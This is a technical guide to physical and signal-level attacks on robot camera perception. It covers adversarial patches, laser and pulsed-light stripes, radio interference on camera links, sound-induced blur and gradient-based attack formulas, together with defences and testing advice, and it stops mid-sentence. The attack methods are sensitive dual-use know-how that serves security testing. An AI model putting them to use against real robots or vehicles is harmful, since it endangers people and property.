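# Attacks on camera-based robot perception: how corrupted images affect recognition, mapping and grasping, and how to test and protect a robot

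## How a robot uses cameras, and how its images can be corrupted

A camera-based robot uses images to work out what is ahead, where it is and where to move its arm, so anything that alters the images can alter its movements. The cause may be an accident, such as dust on a lens or low sun through an open door. It may also be an attack, in which a person changes the scene, the light, the camera or its signal to make the robot make mistakes. Research on such attacks began with programs that label photographs and then turned mainly to self-driving cars. Much less of it covers robots that build maps and pick things up.

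### From the scene to the movement

A warehouse robot with an arm on a wheeled base has driven to a shelf to pick up a box. Light from the ceiling lamps bounces off the box into the robot's camera. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), short for "systematization of knowledge", is a survey of camera security in self-driving cars. It divides the path of an image into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, the preparation of the data, and the application. An image from a robot's camera follows much the same path.

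The lens focuses light on the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. The cells cannot tell colours apart, so each has a tiny colour filter over it. In the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, every block of four cells has one red, one blue and two green filters. A circuit then turns the measurements into numbers. Many chips do this row by row, which is called a rolling shutter, so the top and bottom of a picture come from slightly different moments. The chip may also correct dead pixels, crop the picture and reduce noise before it sends the data down a cable.

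At the other end of the cable, an image signal processor works out the missing colours of each pixel from its neighbours. It usually also reduces the number of brightness levels, and it may correct the colours, scale the picture or compress it. The picture then goes to the software that looks for a box. The software can send exposure settings back to the camera based on pictures it has already received, so a glaring light in one picture can affect how the camera takes the next.

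Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in their *SoK* on false sensor signals, describe the rest of the path, from the picture to the motors, as a loop. Perception software estimates the robot's position and speed and detects the objects around it. Planning software chooses what to do, and control software drives the motors. Once the robot has moved, the camera has a new view and the loop starts again. Errors can also spread through the loop. In one attack they describe, false motion readings trigger a correction for a shake that never happened, which blurs the picture and makes recognition fail.

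Tests on stored pictures miss these effects, but a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions change what its camera records next, can catch them. The result is usually given as the task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task.

### What the cameras deliver and what the robot needs

An RGB camera records red, green and blue light but not distance. Software can estimate distance from a single RGB image, but only from learned cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the floor. An RGB-D camera records colour and distance for each pixel. A stereo camera consists of two cameras a known distance apart, and its software calculates depth by matching points between their images.

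The warehouse robot uses these pictures to recognise boxes and find its way. Recognition names a box and marks where it is in the picture, using outlines, colours and print. To find its way, the robot uses SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map while tracking the robot's position in it. SLAM depends on features, which are distinctive image points, such as corners, that software can find again in another image. It also depends on those points staying where they are. Visual odometry estimates the camera's motion from successive images, and loop closure recognises a place visited before and corrects the map to fit. SLAM matters more indoors than on a road because satellite positioning does not work indoors. Xu and colleagues point out that indoor vehicles typically fall back on SLAM or on an IMU (inertial measurement unit), which measures acceleration and rotation.

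Grasping requires more precise measurements than driving. The robot must measure the distance and shape of the nearest surfaces to within the clearance of its gripper. An error of two centimetres hardly matters when a robot is driving down an aisle, but it can make a gripper finger hit the side of the box.

Some newer robots combine these jobs in a single neural network, called a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into movements. Many robots also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They combine its measurements with those from the cameras and the IMU into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion.

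### Four points of entry

To decide what to test for, a tester can start by asking where on the path from scene to motors somebody could interfere. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras into changes to the scene, light sent into the camera, and changes to the camera itself. Attacks on the data or software make a fourth group.

An attacker can corrupt a robot's images by changing the scene in front of the camera, and the standard tool for this is the adversarial patch. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make a vision system err. A patch is a perturbation confined to one area, which an attacker can print and place in the scene. Placing it is easy, because the attacker needs only one visit to a spot that the camera will see. Xu and colleagues put the cost of stickers below 100 dollars. Designing the patch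 is harder, because the attacker needs the robot's vision model, or a similar one, to test it on. The patch also has to work despite changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance, flaws in printing, and sensor noise, which *AdvScene* (2026) calls the central challenge of physical attacks.

Bystanders can see a patch, but Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) argue in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that people may mistake it for decoration, street art or vandalism and leave it alone. Changes to an object's shape are harder to spot. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes deformations that people barely notice but that make robot manipulation fail.

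An attacker can use light from a projector, laser or lamp to change what a camera records without changing any object. A projector needs no physical contact with its target (*CAPAA*, 2025), but it does need a line of sight, and the attack stops when the light goes off. A projected pattern may also depend on a particular recognition model and camera position, a weakness *CAPAA* aims to reduce. According to *VIPA* (2026), an early light-based attack searched over only five numbers, which set the position and colour of a single pixel. Bystanders would notice most visible projections, but a camera may respond to infrared light that people cannot see.

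**The camera hardware.** An attacker with a few minutes alone at a parked robot can put a translucent sticker on the lens or scratch its cover. A strange sticker shows an inspector that someone has tampered with the camera, but a scratch looks like ordinary wear. The scratch that He and colleagues study has no effect until a bright light strikes it. They assume the attacker knows roughly the camera's focal length, aperture and sensor size, which manufacturers publish, and has a stand-in for the vision model to experiment on. Sound and electromagnetic interference can disturb a camera without anyone touching it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, notes that this takes close range and precise aim.

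**The data or software.** An attacker can also alter image data after the camera captures them. Kühr and colleagues describe an attack that injects false image data on the link between the camera and its processor, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list one that intercepts camera data before the operating system handles them. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites exploitable weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, software that many robots use to pass messages between their parts. In a backdoor attack, which begins earlier, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. All these attacks require access to a network, a device or a supplier, and a person near the robot would see nothing unusual.

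### Chance or design, digital or physical, any error or a chosen one

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, while a black-box attack works without it. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, add a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial access, typically through a programming interface. They note that white-box access is common when the robot's software is open source. A company that builds on a freely published model should assume that attackers have it too.

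Digital attacks change pixel values directly, while physical attacks change the scene or the camera. The lens and image sensor then turn the physical change into pixel values, losing some of its detail. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, but a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong answer the attacker chose.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny, chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Melis, Demontis and colleagues tested such changes on iCub, a humanoid research robot, in an early study called *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017). iCub learns to recognise objects that a human teacher shows it and names. It lacks the computing power to retrain a large network, so it uses one already trained on a public photo collection. That network turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a small classifier, which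 the robot can retrain quickly, uses these numbers to identify the object.

For a picture x, the classifier gives each known object k a score f_k(x) and answers with the highest. Melis and colleagues measured the lead of one object over its nearest rival:

Ω(x) = f_k(x) − max f_l(x), taken over all other objects l ≠ k

In the untargeted attack, k is the true object, and the attacker lowers Ω until another object scores higher. In the targeted attack, k is the wrong object that the attacker wants, and the attacker raises Ω. Both work within a fixed limit on the total change to the pixels. On pictures of 28 household objects, accuracy fell as the limit rose, and a change that people can barely see made the classifier label a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. Melis and colleagues plotted the whole curve of accuracy against the size of the change. Testers should ask for the same curve, because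 knowing that an attack succeeded means little without knowing how large a change it took.

Melis and colleagues also added random noise and deliberately designed noise to images, changing them by the same total amount in each case, and measured how far the network's 4,096 numbers moved. Random noise moved them by 0.022 on average and designed noise by 2.386, about a hundred times as far. A robot that tolerates random noise may therefore still be very vulnerable to an attack of the same size.

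We can infer less from the result about natural corruption, which is unintended image damage such as blur, fog, glare or dirt on the lens. This damage can be far worse than faint pixel noise; a smear, for example, can cover the whole label. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. The robot needs protection from both, but testers sample the conditions it will meet to test for accidents, whereas they have to search for the worst case to test for attacks.

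Melis and colleagues confined one set of changes to the detergent's label, which made them easier to see, and proposed printing the result as a sticker. They took all their measurements from stored pictures, and did not make the sticker or test a robot. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether such stickers would work in a room. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe experiments from 2017 in which altered stop signs fooled a network only at some distances and angles. Later attacks cope better with a moving viewpoint, so those experiments are no longer very reassuring, but success on digital images still doesn't establish that an attack will work on physical objects.

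### A threat table for the warehouse robot

The table applies this to the warehouse robot. Its entries are examples, and a real table would name the actual camera, software and people.

| Entry point | Attack to test for | Access and knowledge needed | What a bystander sees | Accident with a similar effect | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Printed patch on a box or shelf | Permission to ship a box or walk the aisle; the vision model or one like it | An odd label or poster | Torn wrapping, identical shelves | Robot picks the wrong box or loses its place |
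| Light | Pattern or beam from a projector or lamp | Line of sight while the robot works; the camera's position | A patch of light, or nothing if it is infrared | Low sun, reflections off plastic film | Robot misses the box or misjudges depth |
| Camera hardware | Scratch or sticker on the lens cover | Minutes alone with a parked robot; the camera type and a stand-in model | Wear, or a small sticker | Dust, scratches, a knocked mounting | Gripper closes in the wrong place |
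| Data or software | Altered images on the way to the software; a doctored update | A cable, network or supplier account; details of the software | Nothing | Dropped images, the wrong calibration file | Any of the above |

For most warehouses, the scene is the first thing to test, because boxes arrive from outside and an attacker could send a patch by post without entering the building. No vision test can settle the last row, so somebody has to check who can log in, whether the messages between camera and software carry proof of their origin, and where updates come from.

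An error may also have to last for some time to do harm. Zhang and colleagues rate attacks by continuity, meaning how reliably they produce the error in picture after picture, because tracking software can ignore an object's disappearance if it lasts only an instant. A patch that hides a box in every picture while the arm descends is therefore more likely to do harm than one that hides it in one picture out of ten, which may do none.

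### What the surveys cover and what they miss

The surveys give a rough idea of how much evidence there is for each row, though they count different things. Kühr and colleagues tabulated 42 security papers, of which 14 concern the scene or its lighting, 15 the lens and sensor, 8 the application and only 5 the image signal processor. They found no research aimed at the processing on the chip itself, and none devoted purely to defences in the physical world.

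Li and colleagues draw on more than 500 papers. Their table of attacks on visual perception lists 29, split almost evenly between digital and physical attacks, and 20 of them assume white-box access. Their table of attacks on spatial perception lists 28, most of them against LiDAR or systems that detect and track objects in three dimensions. Two concern camera-based SLAM and one concerns stereo depth. This second table doesn't list an RGB-D camera as the target of any attack, although such cameras are common on robot arms.

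Other surveys also count untried attacks. Xu and colleagues used a diagram to trace every route they could find from a false sensor reading to a wrong movement. They found 103, of which earlier work had demonstrated 26. They judge most of the other 77 easy to realise with known techniques, and they built prototypes for the remaining kinds on recorded driving data and in simulation. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and list 12 overlooked threats, such as delaying one sensor so that its data no longer match another's. They tried three of the 12 on recorded driving data. They also found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localization, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system that uses sensor fusion. Many published success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a robot with several kinds of sensor.

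Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers, from physical parts to cloud services, and write that no earlier survey rigorously covers all four, although their own comparison table credits a Chinese-language survey on governance with doing so. They have better grounds for their complaint that most surveys list threats part by part without following an error from one part to the next. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 237 papers on defences and conclude, similarly, that researchers mostly check whether a defence restores the right label and seldom check whether the machine then behaves safely.

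For the warehouse robot, the biggest gap in the research concerns the arm. The surveys by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues deal with vehicles, and both leave out systems in which a single network turns sensor data into commands, as a VLA model does. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* cites three studies of grasping and one of visual SLAM in its summary of earlier attacks on robots.

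## Interference with the camera itself

An attacker can corrupt a robot's images without changing the objects or lighting around it. A laser can overload the image sensor, radio waves can damage the data in the cable, and sound can cause false readings in the motion sensor that steadies the picture. Three studies from 2021 to 2023 explained how these attacks work and measured their effect on software that recognises cars, people and traffic lights. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same kinds of signal on robot arms.

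### Laser glare and coloured stripes

A cell on an image sensor can measure light only up to a limit. Beyond that limit the cell saturates, which means that it reports its highest value however much more light arrives. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, modelled what a laser aimed into the lens does to each pixel:

new value = min(old value + I × f(λ), 255)

The formula applies separately to red, green and blue. I is the strength of the laser, f(λ) is the share of the laser's light that the cells for that colour register, and 255 is the highest value a pixel can have. On one sensor, the green cells register about 60% of green light, and the red and blue cells register less than 10%. A weak green laser therefore tints the picture green, while a strong one raises all three colours to 255 and turns the picture white.

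A white picture hides everything from the robot, but simple software can detect it and stop the robot. A coloured stripe is harder to detect because it can change how one object looks and leave the rest of the picture looking normal. Stripes appear because the rolling shutter reads the image row by row.

Suppose a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, or one row every 20 microseconds. A light switching on and off at 500 Hz completes one cycle every 2 milliseconds. Ten cycles pass while the sensor reads the picture, so the picture shows ten pairs of bands, each with 50 light rows followed by 50 dark ones. People see a steady light because 500 Hz is too fast for the eye.

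This assumes that each row collects light for only an instant. If each row collects light for 2 milliseconds, it takes in exactly one full cycle no matter when it starts, so all rows receive the same amount and the stripes vanish. At 3 milliseconds the stripes return, but the brightest rows receive only twice as much light as the dimmest. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) notes that long exposures generally weaken the stripes. The attack therefore works better in a brightly lit aisle, where the camera uses short exposures, than in a dim one.

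To cause a lasting error, an attacker must also match the light to the camera so that the stripes stay in place. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that drifting stripes make the label assigned to a traffic sign change from moment to moment. At 50 pictures a second, each picture starts 20 milliseconds after the last, at the same point in the light's cycle, so the stripes stand still. At 30 pictures a second, 16⅔ cycles pass between pictures, so the stripes land 33 rows lower each time. Stripes alone don't prove an attack, because many mains-powered lamps flicker at 100 or 120 Hz. At 100 Hz, the same sensor would show two broad cycles of 500 rows each.

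Yan and colleagues used one laser pulse per picture to produce a single stripe, red over green traffic lights and green over red ones. The stripe had to cover the whole traffic light, because a stripe across part of it broke up its outline and the software often missed it. Across five cameras and two recognition programs, the software read green as red in 45% of trials and red as green in 21%. It found no traffic light in a further 27% and 35% of trials, respectively. On the most vulnerable camera, the two colour changes succeeded in 86% and 30% of trials. A traffic light is an unusually good target because its colour is the only thing the software has to read. A box with a printed label also has an outline and text, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a stripe would make a robot pick the wrong box.

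Aiming the laser is the hard part. In one set of trials, the researchers fixed the laser inside a car and changed the recognised colour over successive pictures in 23 of 27 runs. They then aimed by hand through a telescope from 40 to 80 metres away while the car drove at up to 20 km/h. They kept the beam on the camera in nearly 90% of 88 runs, but changed the recognised colour in only 25. In tests with a stationary camera, the attack mostly worked only within 45 degrees of the direction the camera faced. The attacker also needs to know how often the camera takes a picture, and cannot see where in the image the stripe lands. Warehouse robots are easier targets in that they move more slowly than cars and are closer to the attacker, but racks block the view and a camera on a moving arm keeps turning away.

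### Lost rows and purple bands

The wires between the image sensor and the processor can act as antennas. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) showed how radio interference on these wires produces the purple bands that owners of phones and small cameras had reported for years.

One camera link that researchers have studied sends each image one row at a time. It carries each signal as the voltage difference between two wires, so interference that affects both wires equally cancels out. Strong interference affects them unequally and damages some rows. The receiver detects and discards each damaged row, but then writes the next good row into the gap.

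When a row goes missing, the rows below it move up, which changes the colours. In the Bayer pattern, rows of blue and green cells alternate with rows of green and red ones. If row 2 is lost, the processor reads row 3's blue and green measurements as green and red. From there down, it mistakes green for red or blue, and red and blue for green. Green values are usually the highest, so most of the picture turns purple. Grey objects keep their colour because their three values are equal. If another row goes missing further down, the rows below it are read correctly again, which leaves a purple band between the two gaps. Losing two neighbouring rows at once does not change the colours.

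The missing rows also leave the picture short. The receiver in this study did not clear its memory between pictures, so the bottom of the new picture still held rows from the previous one. If the end-of-picture signal was also lost, rows from the next picture could fill the space. A few stale rows are hard to notice, but a large loss combines two moments in one image. On a moving robot, the lower part might then show the floor or the gripper where it was a moment earlier.

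Jiang and colleagues produced these faults in eight cameras, five of them in sealed cases. They showed 100 road scenes on a monitor to three of the cameras and passed the pictures to four object detectors, programs that find and name objects. A single band caused an error in 83% to 99% of the pictures, depending on the detector. However, they counted any picture in which at least one object vanished, appeared or was given a different name as a success, and this criterion is easy to meet in a street full of cars. On average, an object vanished in 77% of pictures and was given a different name in 28%. For a robot looking for one particular box, a tester should count how often that box vanishes.

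The attack's maximum range was between 1.5 and 8 centimetres, depending on the camera, and a directional antenna extended it to just over 30 centimetres. The researchers built a battery-powered device for less than 40 dollars that was small enough to hide behind a dashboard camera. An attacker with a moment beside a parked robot could hide one behind its camera. Making a chosen object vanish is harder because the attacker has to know what the camera sees and place the band at the right moment. This worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

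Later work has produced a wider range of patterns. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports rainbow-like stripes from carefully tuned interference, and notes that the processing that removes ordinary sensor noise doesn't remove them. In *GhostShot* (2025), Ren, Jiang and colleagues injected patterns of chosen shape, brightness and colour into CCD cameras. CCD sensors are found mainly in professional and scientific equipment, so the result matters less for most robots, which generally use cheaper CMOS cameras.

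### Blur caused by sound

Some cameras contain an image stabilizer, which measures shaking with an IMU and shifts the lens, the image sensor or the picture the opposite way. Each motion sensor in the IMU measures how far a tiny weight inside it moves. Sound close to the weight's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor registers movement while the camera is still. The stabilizer then corrects for that false movement and blurs the picture.

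In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) calculated how long the smear would be if the stabilizer followed the false readings exactly. A point r pixels from the centre of rotation smears over ω × T × r pixels, where ω is the false rotation in radians per second and T is the exposure in seconds. With ω = 0.5, T = 0.02 and r = 500, the smear is 5 pixels long. Cutting the exposure to 0.005 seconds shortens it to 1.25 pixels.

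A false sideways acceleration reading of a moves the image on the sensor by f × a × T² / (2u), where f is the focal length, T is the exposure time and u is the distance to the object. Distance matters for a robot arm because, with the same camera and the same false reading, the image of a box half a metre away smears 40 times as far as that of a car 20 metres away. Halving the exposure time cuts the smear to a quarter, so dim lighting, which calls for long exposures, makes this attack worse.

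In simulation, Ji and colleagues could hide any chosen object in 400 road photographs from all five detectors they tried. For a physical test, they mounted a phone with a stabilizer in a moving car and placed a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away. The detector missed the chosen object in 98% of the pictures. The attack made it detect a particular object that wasn't there in 44%, and mistake one object for another in 43%. These are averages over only four five-second videos for each kind of attack, and the researchers prepared the sound for each scene from a clear picture taken beforehand. Talking and white noise at the same volume had little effect on the motion sensor. The attack could produce a false rotation reading of 0.5 radians per second from about a metre away. The researchers did not test it on the built-in cameras of a self-driving car.

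Vibration can also impair detection with a camera that has no stabilizer. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) played low tones while a webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor. In two narrow frequency bands, the share of confident detections fell by nearly 10%. They suspect the tones shook the autofocus lens, which is light and free to move. But they had mounted the webcam rigidly on the loudspeaker, so the test shows only the effect of vibration through solid contact, not the distance at which the attack works. A motor or fan that shakes the camera's bracket could accidentally cause the same blur.

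### What raw frames show and which hardware helps

Testers should save the raw frames (the sensor's data before any image processing), the exposure times, the receiver's error log and the motion sensor's readings. The cause of a corrupted image often can't be identified from the processed image alone.

| Cause | Mark in the finished picture | What to check | Hardware that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
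| Strong laser | White area or white picture | Many cells at their maximum even at the shortest exposure | A second camera; a filter for light the camera doesn't need |
| Pulsed light | Coloured or dark stripes, still or drifting | Extra light in whole rows, including on grey objects | A shutter that exposes all rows at once |
| Interference on the link | Purple bands, speckles, parts of two pictures joined | Missing rows, receiver errors, bright spots in the dark | Shielding; rejection of damaged pictures |
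| Sound or vibration | Smears along lines or arcs | Motion readings that disagree with the wheels or arm joints | Damping; a filter on the motion sensor's signal |

Covering the lens is a quick way to tell light from electrical interference, since any bright specks that remain cannot come from the scene. But it won't reveal lost rows, because the colour swaps they cause barely change a black picture. To find those, the tester should film a chart with coloured and grey patches and count the rows. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a two-second raw recording shrank from 384,000 bytes to 380,928, a loss of less than 1%.

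Many image sensors also have optically black pixels, which are permanently covered against light so the camera can use them to set its zero level. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these pixels to detect interference, raising an alarm when a reading exceeds a threshold θ. Interference that raises a reading by δ goes undetected in one row with probability N(θ − δ), where N(x) is the share of normal readings no higher than x. Over r rows, the probability falls to N(θ − δ)^r. An attack with a 90% chance of going undetected in each row would have about one chance in 38,000 of going undetected over 100 rows.

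That calculation treats the rows as independent, but one burst of interference can affect several neighbouring rows, so the real chance of escape is probably higher. Checking more rows also creates more chances for false alarms. In the best case, Zhang and colleagues found a setting at which the method missed 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms at the same rate. If that rate applied to every picture, a camera taking 30 a second would raise a false alarm almost every second. A robot should therefore wait for several suspicious pictures in a row before it stops. The method needs no new parts, but the robot's software must be able to read the covered cells.

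Shielding the cable and connectors is the first defence against radio interference, and Jiang and colleagues consider it the most effective. A certificate of electromagnetic compatibility is not enough, because the tests deal with accidental interference. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks succeeded against compliant equipment. Error checks on the link help only if the software acts on them. In *GlitchHiker*, the receiver detected the damaged rows, but the processor still built a picture from the rest. A safer design would count the rows, discard any incomplete picture and alert the robot to the loss. An attacker could still stop the robot by spoiling every picture, but the robot would not act on a false one.

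Optical filters offer only partial protection. An infrared filter blocks beams that people cannot see but lets visible lasers through, because the camera needs visible light. RGB-D cameras that measure depth with infrared light also cannot block that light at their depth sensor. Yan and colleagues propose a shutter that reads rows in random order. In their simulation, this scattered the laser's stripe across the whole picture. Robot builders cannot alter the chip, but they can buy a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once. Pulsed light then tints the entire picture instead of one object, though a strong laser can still blind the camera.

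Ji and colleagues suggest defending against sound attacks by wrapping the motion sensor in sound-absorbing material, filtering its signal, or adding a microphone to detect the attack. Switching the stabilizer off may be simpler on a slow robot with a firmly mounted camera, if the pictures stay sharp in normal work.

A second camera is useful only if the same interference doesn't reach both. Yan and colleagues describe a laser spot 15 centimetres wide at 40 metres, enough to cover both lenses of a small stereo camera. Radio interference can also disturb several devices at once. The second camera should therefore sit well away from the first and have its own cable. If the two disagree about whether a box is there, the robot may not be able to determine which is right, but it can stop before it reaches for the box.

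## Altered objects and scenes that mislead object recognition

Recognition software combines weak evidence from thousands of pixels, and an attacker who knows how it weighs that evidence can shift the result with a printed pattern, projected light or, against some newer models, plain words on a sign. Adding a second camera does little against a patch stuck on a box, because both cameras photograph the same patch.

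### Why tiny changes can flip an answer

The simplest recognition program is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, three colour values for each pixel, and each input runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Suppose a score above zero means "box", a picture of a box scores 1, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001.

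The attacker may change each input by at most 2/255, which is too little for most people to notice. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every input with a positive weight and brightens every input with a negative one. All the changes then push the same way:

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

The score falls from 1 to −0.18, and the box is no longer a box. If a coin toss decides whether to darken or brighten each input, most of the pushes cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388:

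388 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003

This second figure applies when all the weights are the same size, and it is slightly higher when they aren't. Either way, the score hardly changes, which helps explain why designed noise affected iCub's network so much more than random noise did.

A neural network isn't linear, but over such small changes it often behaves almost as if it were. Its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input, does the job of the weights. Let L(x, y) be the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true label y of picture x a low score. The fast gradient sign method raises the loss in one step:

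x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its pluses and minuses, and ε is the largest change allowed. For a linear classifier, no other change within the limit works better. In a network the gradient shifts along the way, so the iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(k+1) = clip(x(k) + α × sign(∇L(x(k), y)))

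"Clip" moves any input that is too far from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. To make the model output a particular wrong label t, the attacker instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(x, t).

Both methods need white-box access, but a change designed on a similar model may transfer to the real one.

### From changed pixels to a printed patch

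A printer can't reproduce a change of 2/255 reliably, and camera noise may swamp it. Physical attackers therefore usually use a patch, whose colours they can change as strongly as they like. The patch also has to work in pictures that the attacker has never seen. The usual method, expectation over transformation, looks for the patch p with the lowest average loss over many simulated pictures:

minimise E[J(f(A(x, p, t)))]

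In this formula, x is a picture of a scene, and t is a random draw of viewpoint, lighting and printing error. The function A pastes the patch into the picture under those conditions, f is the vision model, J is the attacker's loss, and E is the average over many draws of x and t.

Suppose patch 1 cuts a detector's confidence in an object from 0.9 to 0.1 in one view but only to 0.8 in four others, for an average of 0.66. Patch 2 cuts it to 0.4 in all five views. The method selects patch 2 because its average is lower. If the detector ignores anything below 0.5, patch 2 also hides the object in every view. But the method would select a third patch over both if it cut confidence to 0.1 in four views and left it at 0.9 in the fifth, because the average would be only 0.26. The robot would still detect the object clearly in one of every five views.

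Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, add two penalties to the loss, one for colours that printers can't reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In digital tests on cars seen from above, patches designed without the second penalty lowered the detector's confidence by 33%, compared with about 80% for a moderate penalty and 47% for a very strong one. Averaging over simulated rain, fog and other weather during design reduced the drop in confidence caused by a roof patch from 73% to 54%, and didn't make the patch more effective on test pictures with simulated weather.

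The loss J depends on what the attacker wants. A classifier gives one label to a whole image. A detector proposes many rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score. It then discards the rectangles that score below a threshold and merges duplicates.

| Aim | What the attacker minimises | Success in one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The highest score of any other label, minus the score of the chosen label | The chosen label scores highest |
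| Hidden object | The highest confidence of any rectangle that covers the object | All these rectangles fall below the threshold |
| Invented object | The highest confidence of any rectangle at a chosen empty spot, with a minus sign in front | One rectangle there rises above the threshold |

Hiding an object is hard because the detector still finds it if a single rectangle survives. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes patches that also push the rectangles away from the person and disrupt the merging of duplicates. The researchers designed patches using each of eight detectors, then tested them on all eight by pasting them into photographs. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. It fell below 45% for every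 pairing of design and test detector, from a baseline they set at 100% for the same photographs without patches.

For the other two aims, Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe ShapeShifter, which used expectation over transformation to make a detector consistently mistake stop signs for other objects. They also describe posters that look like part of the road surface but make a car's detector register an obstacle that isn't there.

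### Printed patches in front of real cameras

Many digital patches lose most of their effect when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), two common detectors recognised unaltered objects with average confidences of 0.96 and 0.98. Digital patches cut these to 0.55 and 0.77, but the printed versions cut them only to 0.88 and 0.93. The printed patches had about a fifth of the digital effect on the first detector and a quarter on the second.

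Patches designed for printing can work much better. Yan, Hu and colleagues put a 24-centimetre patch on volunteers and filmed them from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. They ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), an A4 patch on a pedestrian's chest made a detector miss the person in close-range video from a car. With a blank sheet of paper in place of the patch, the detector's confidence stayed above 0.9.

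These distances are realistic for a robot arm, whose camera may be less than a metre from the box when it starts to reach, but they are short for a driving robot. At 10 metres, a poster would have to measure 1.6 metres to look as big as a 24-centimetre patch does at 1.5 metres.

The blank sheet is an important control because any patch covers part of the object. When Woo and Lee pasted a designed patch onto car roofs in aerial pictures, average precision fell from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20%, so nearly three quarters of the loss came from simply having a patch there. A tester who compares a designed patch only with a bare object will overestimate the effect of the design.

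The most convincing result on a moving robot comes from *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which tested an attack on drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a rectangle around the person in its camera image and keeps its distance by keeping the rectangle the same size. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the rectangle shrink, so the drone flies closer. If the pattern always halved the rectangle's height, a drone following at 10 metres would have to move in to 5 metres to restore the original size.

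Xie and colleagues used a pattern to pull their own drone within range of capture, sensor interference or a crash in 100% of closed-loop tests where they had full knowledge of the tracking model. They also pulled in three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, without access to their software. These tests are strong evidence because the pattern had to keep working as the drone approached and its view changed. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that printed patches have also disrupted real robot arms controlled by learned policies.

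### Published attacks against cars on sale

An attack that succeeds against a research model may not work on a product. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

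Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide signs and had worked on unfamiliar models in earlier physical tests. They rebuilt the attacks because none of the original teams had released its code. Their versions succeeded in 61% to 99% of tests against the detectors used in the original papers. They then used two publicly available types of detector to design stickers for stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph in afternoon sun.

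The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. They succeeded in all three runs for the other two, both with stop signs and on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models in the original papers. The older claim may still be true, since it concerned a different car and an attack that made it misread signs, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. But a high success rate on research models is a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a product.

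They suspect that one cause is memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign that they had seen for just one second, even after it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. To invent a sign, it has to work only once. If the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability f(i), then:

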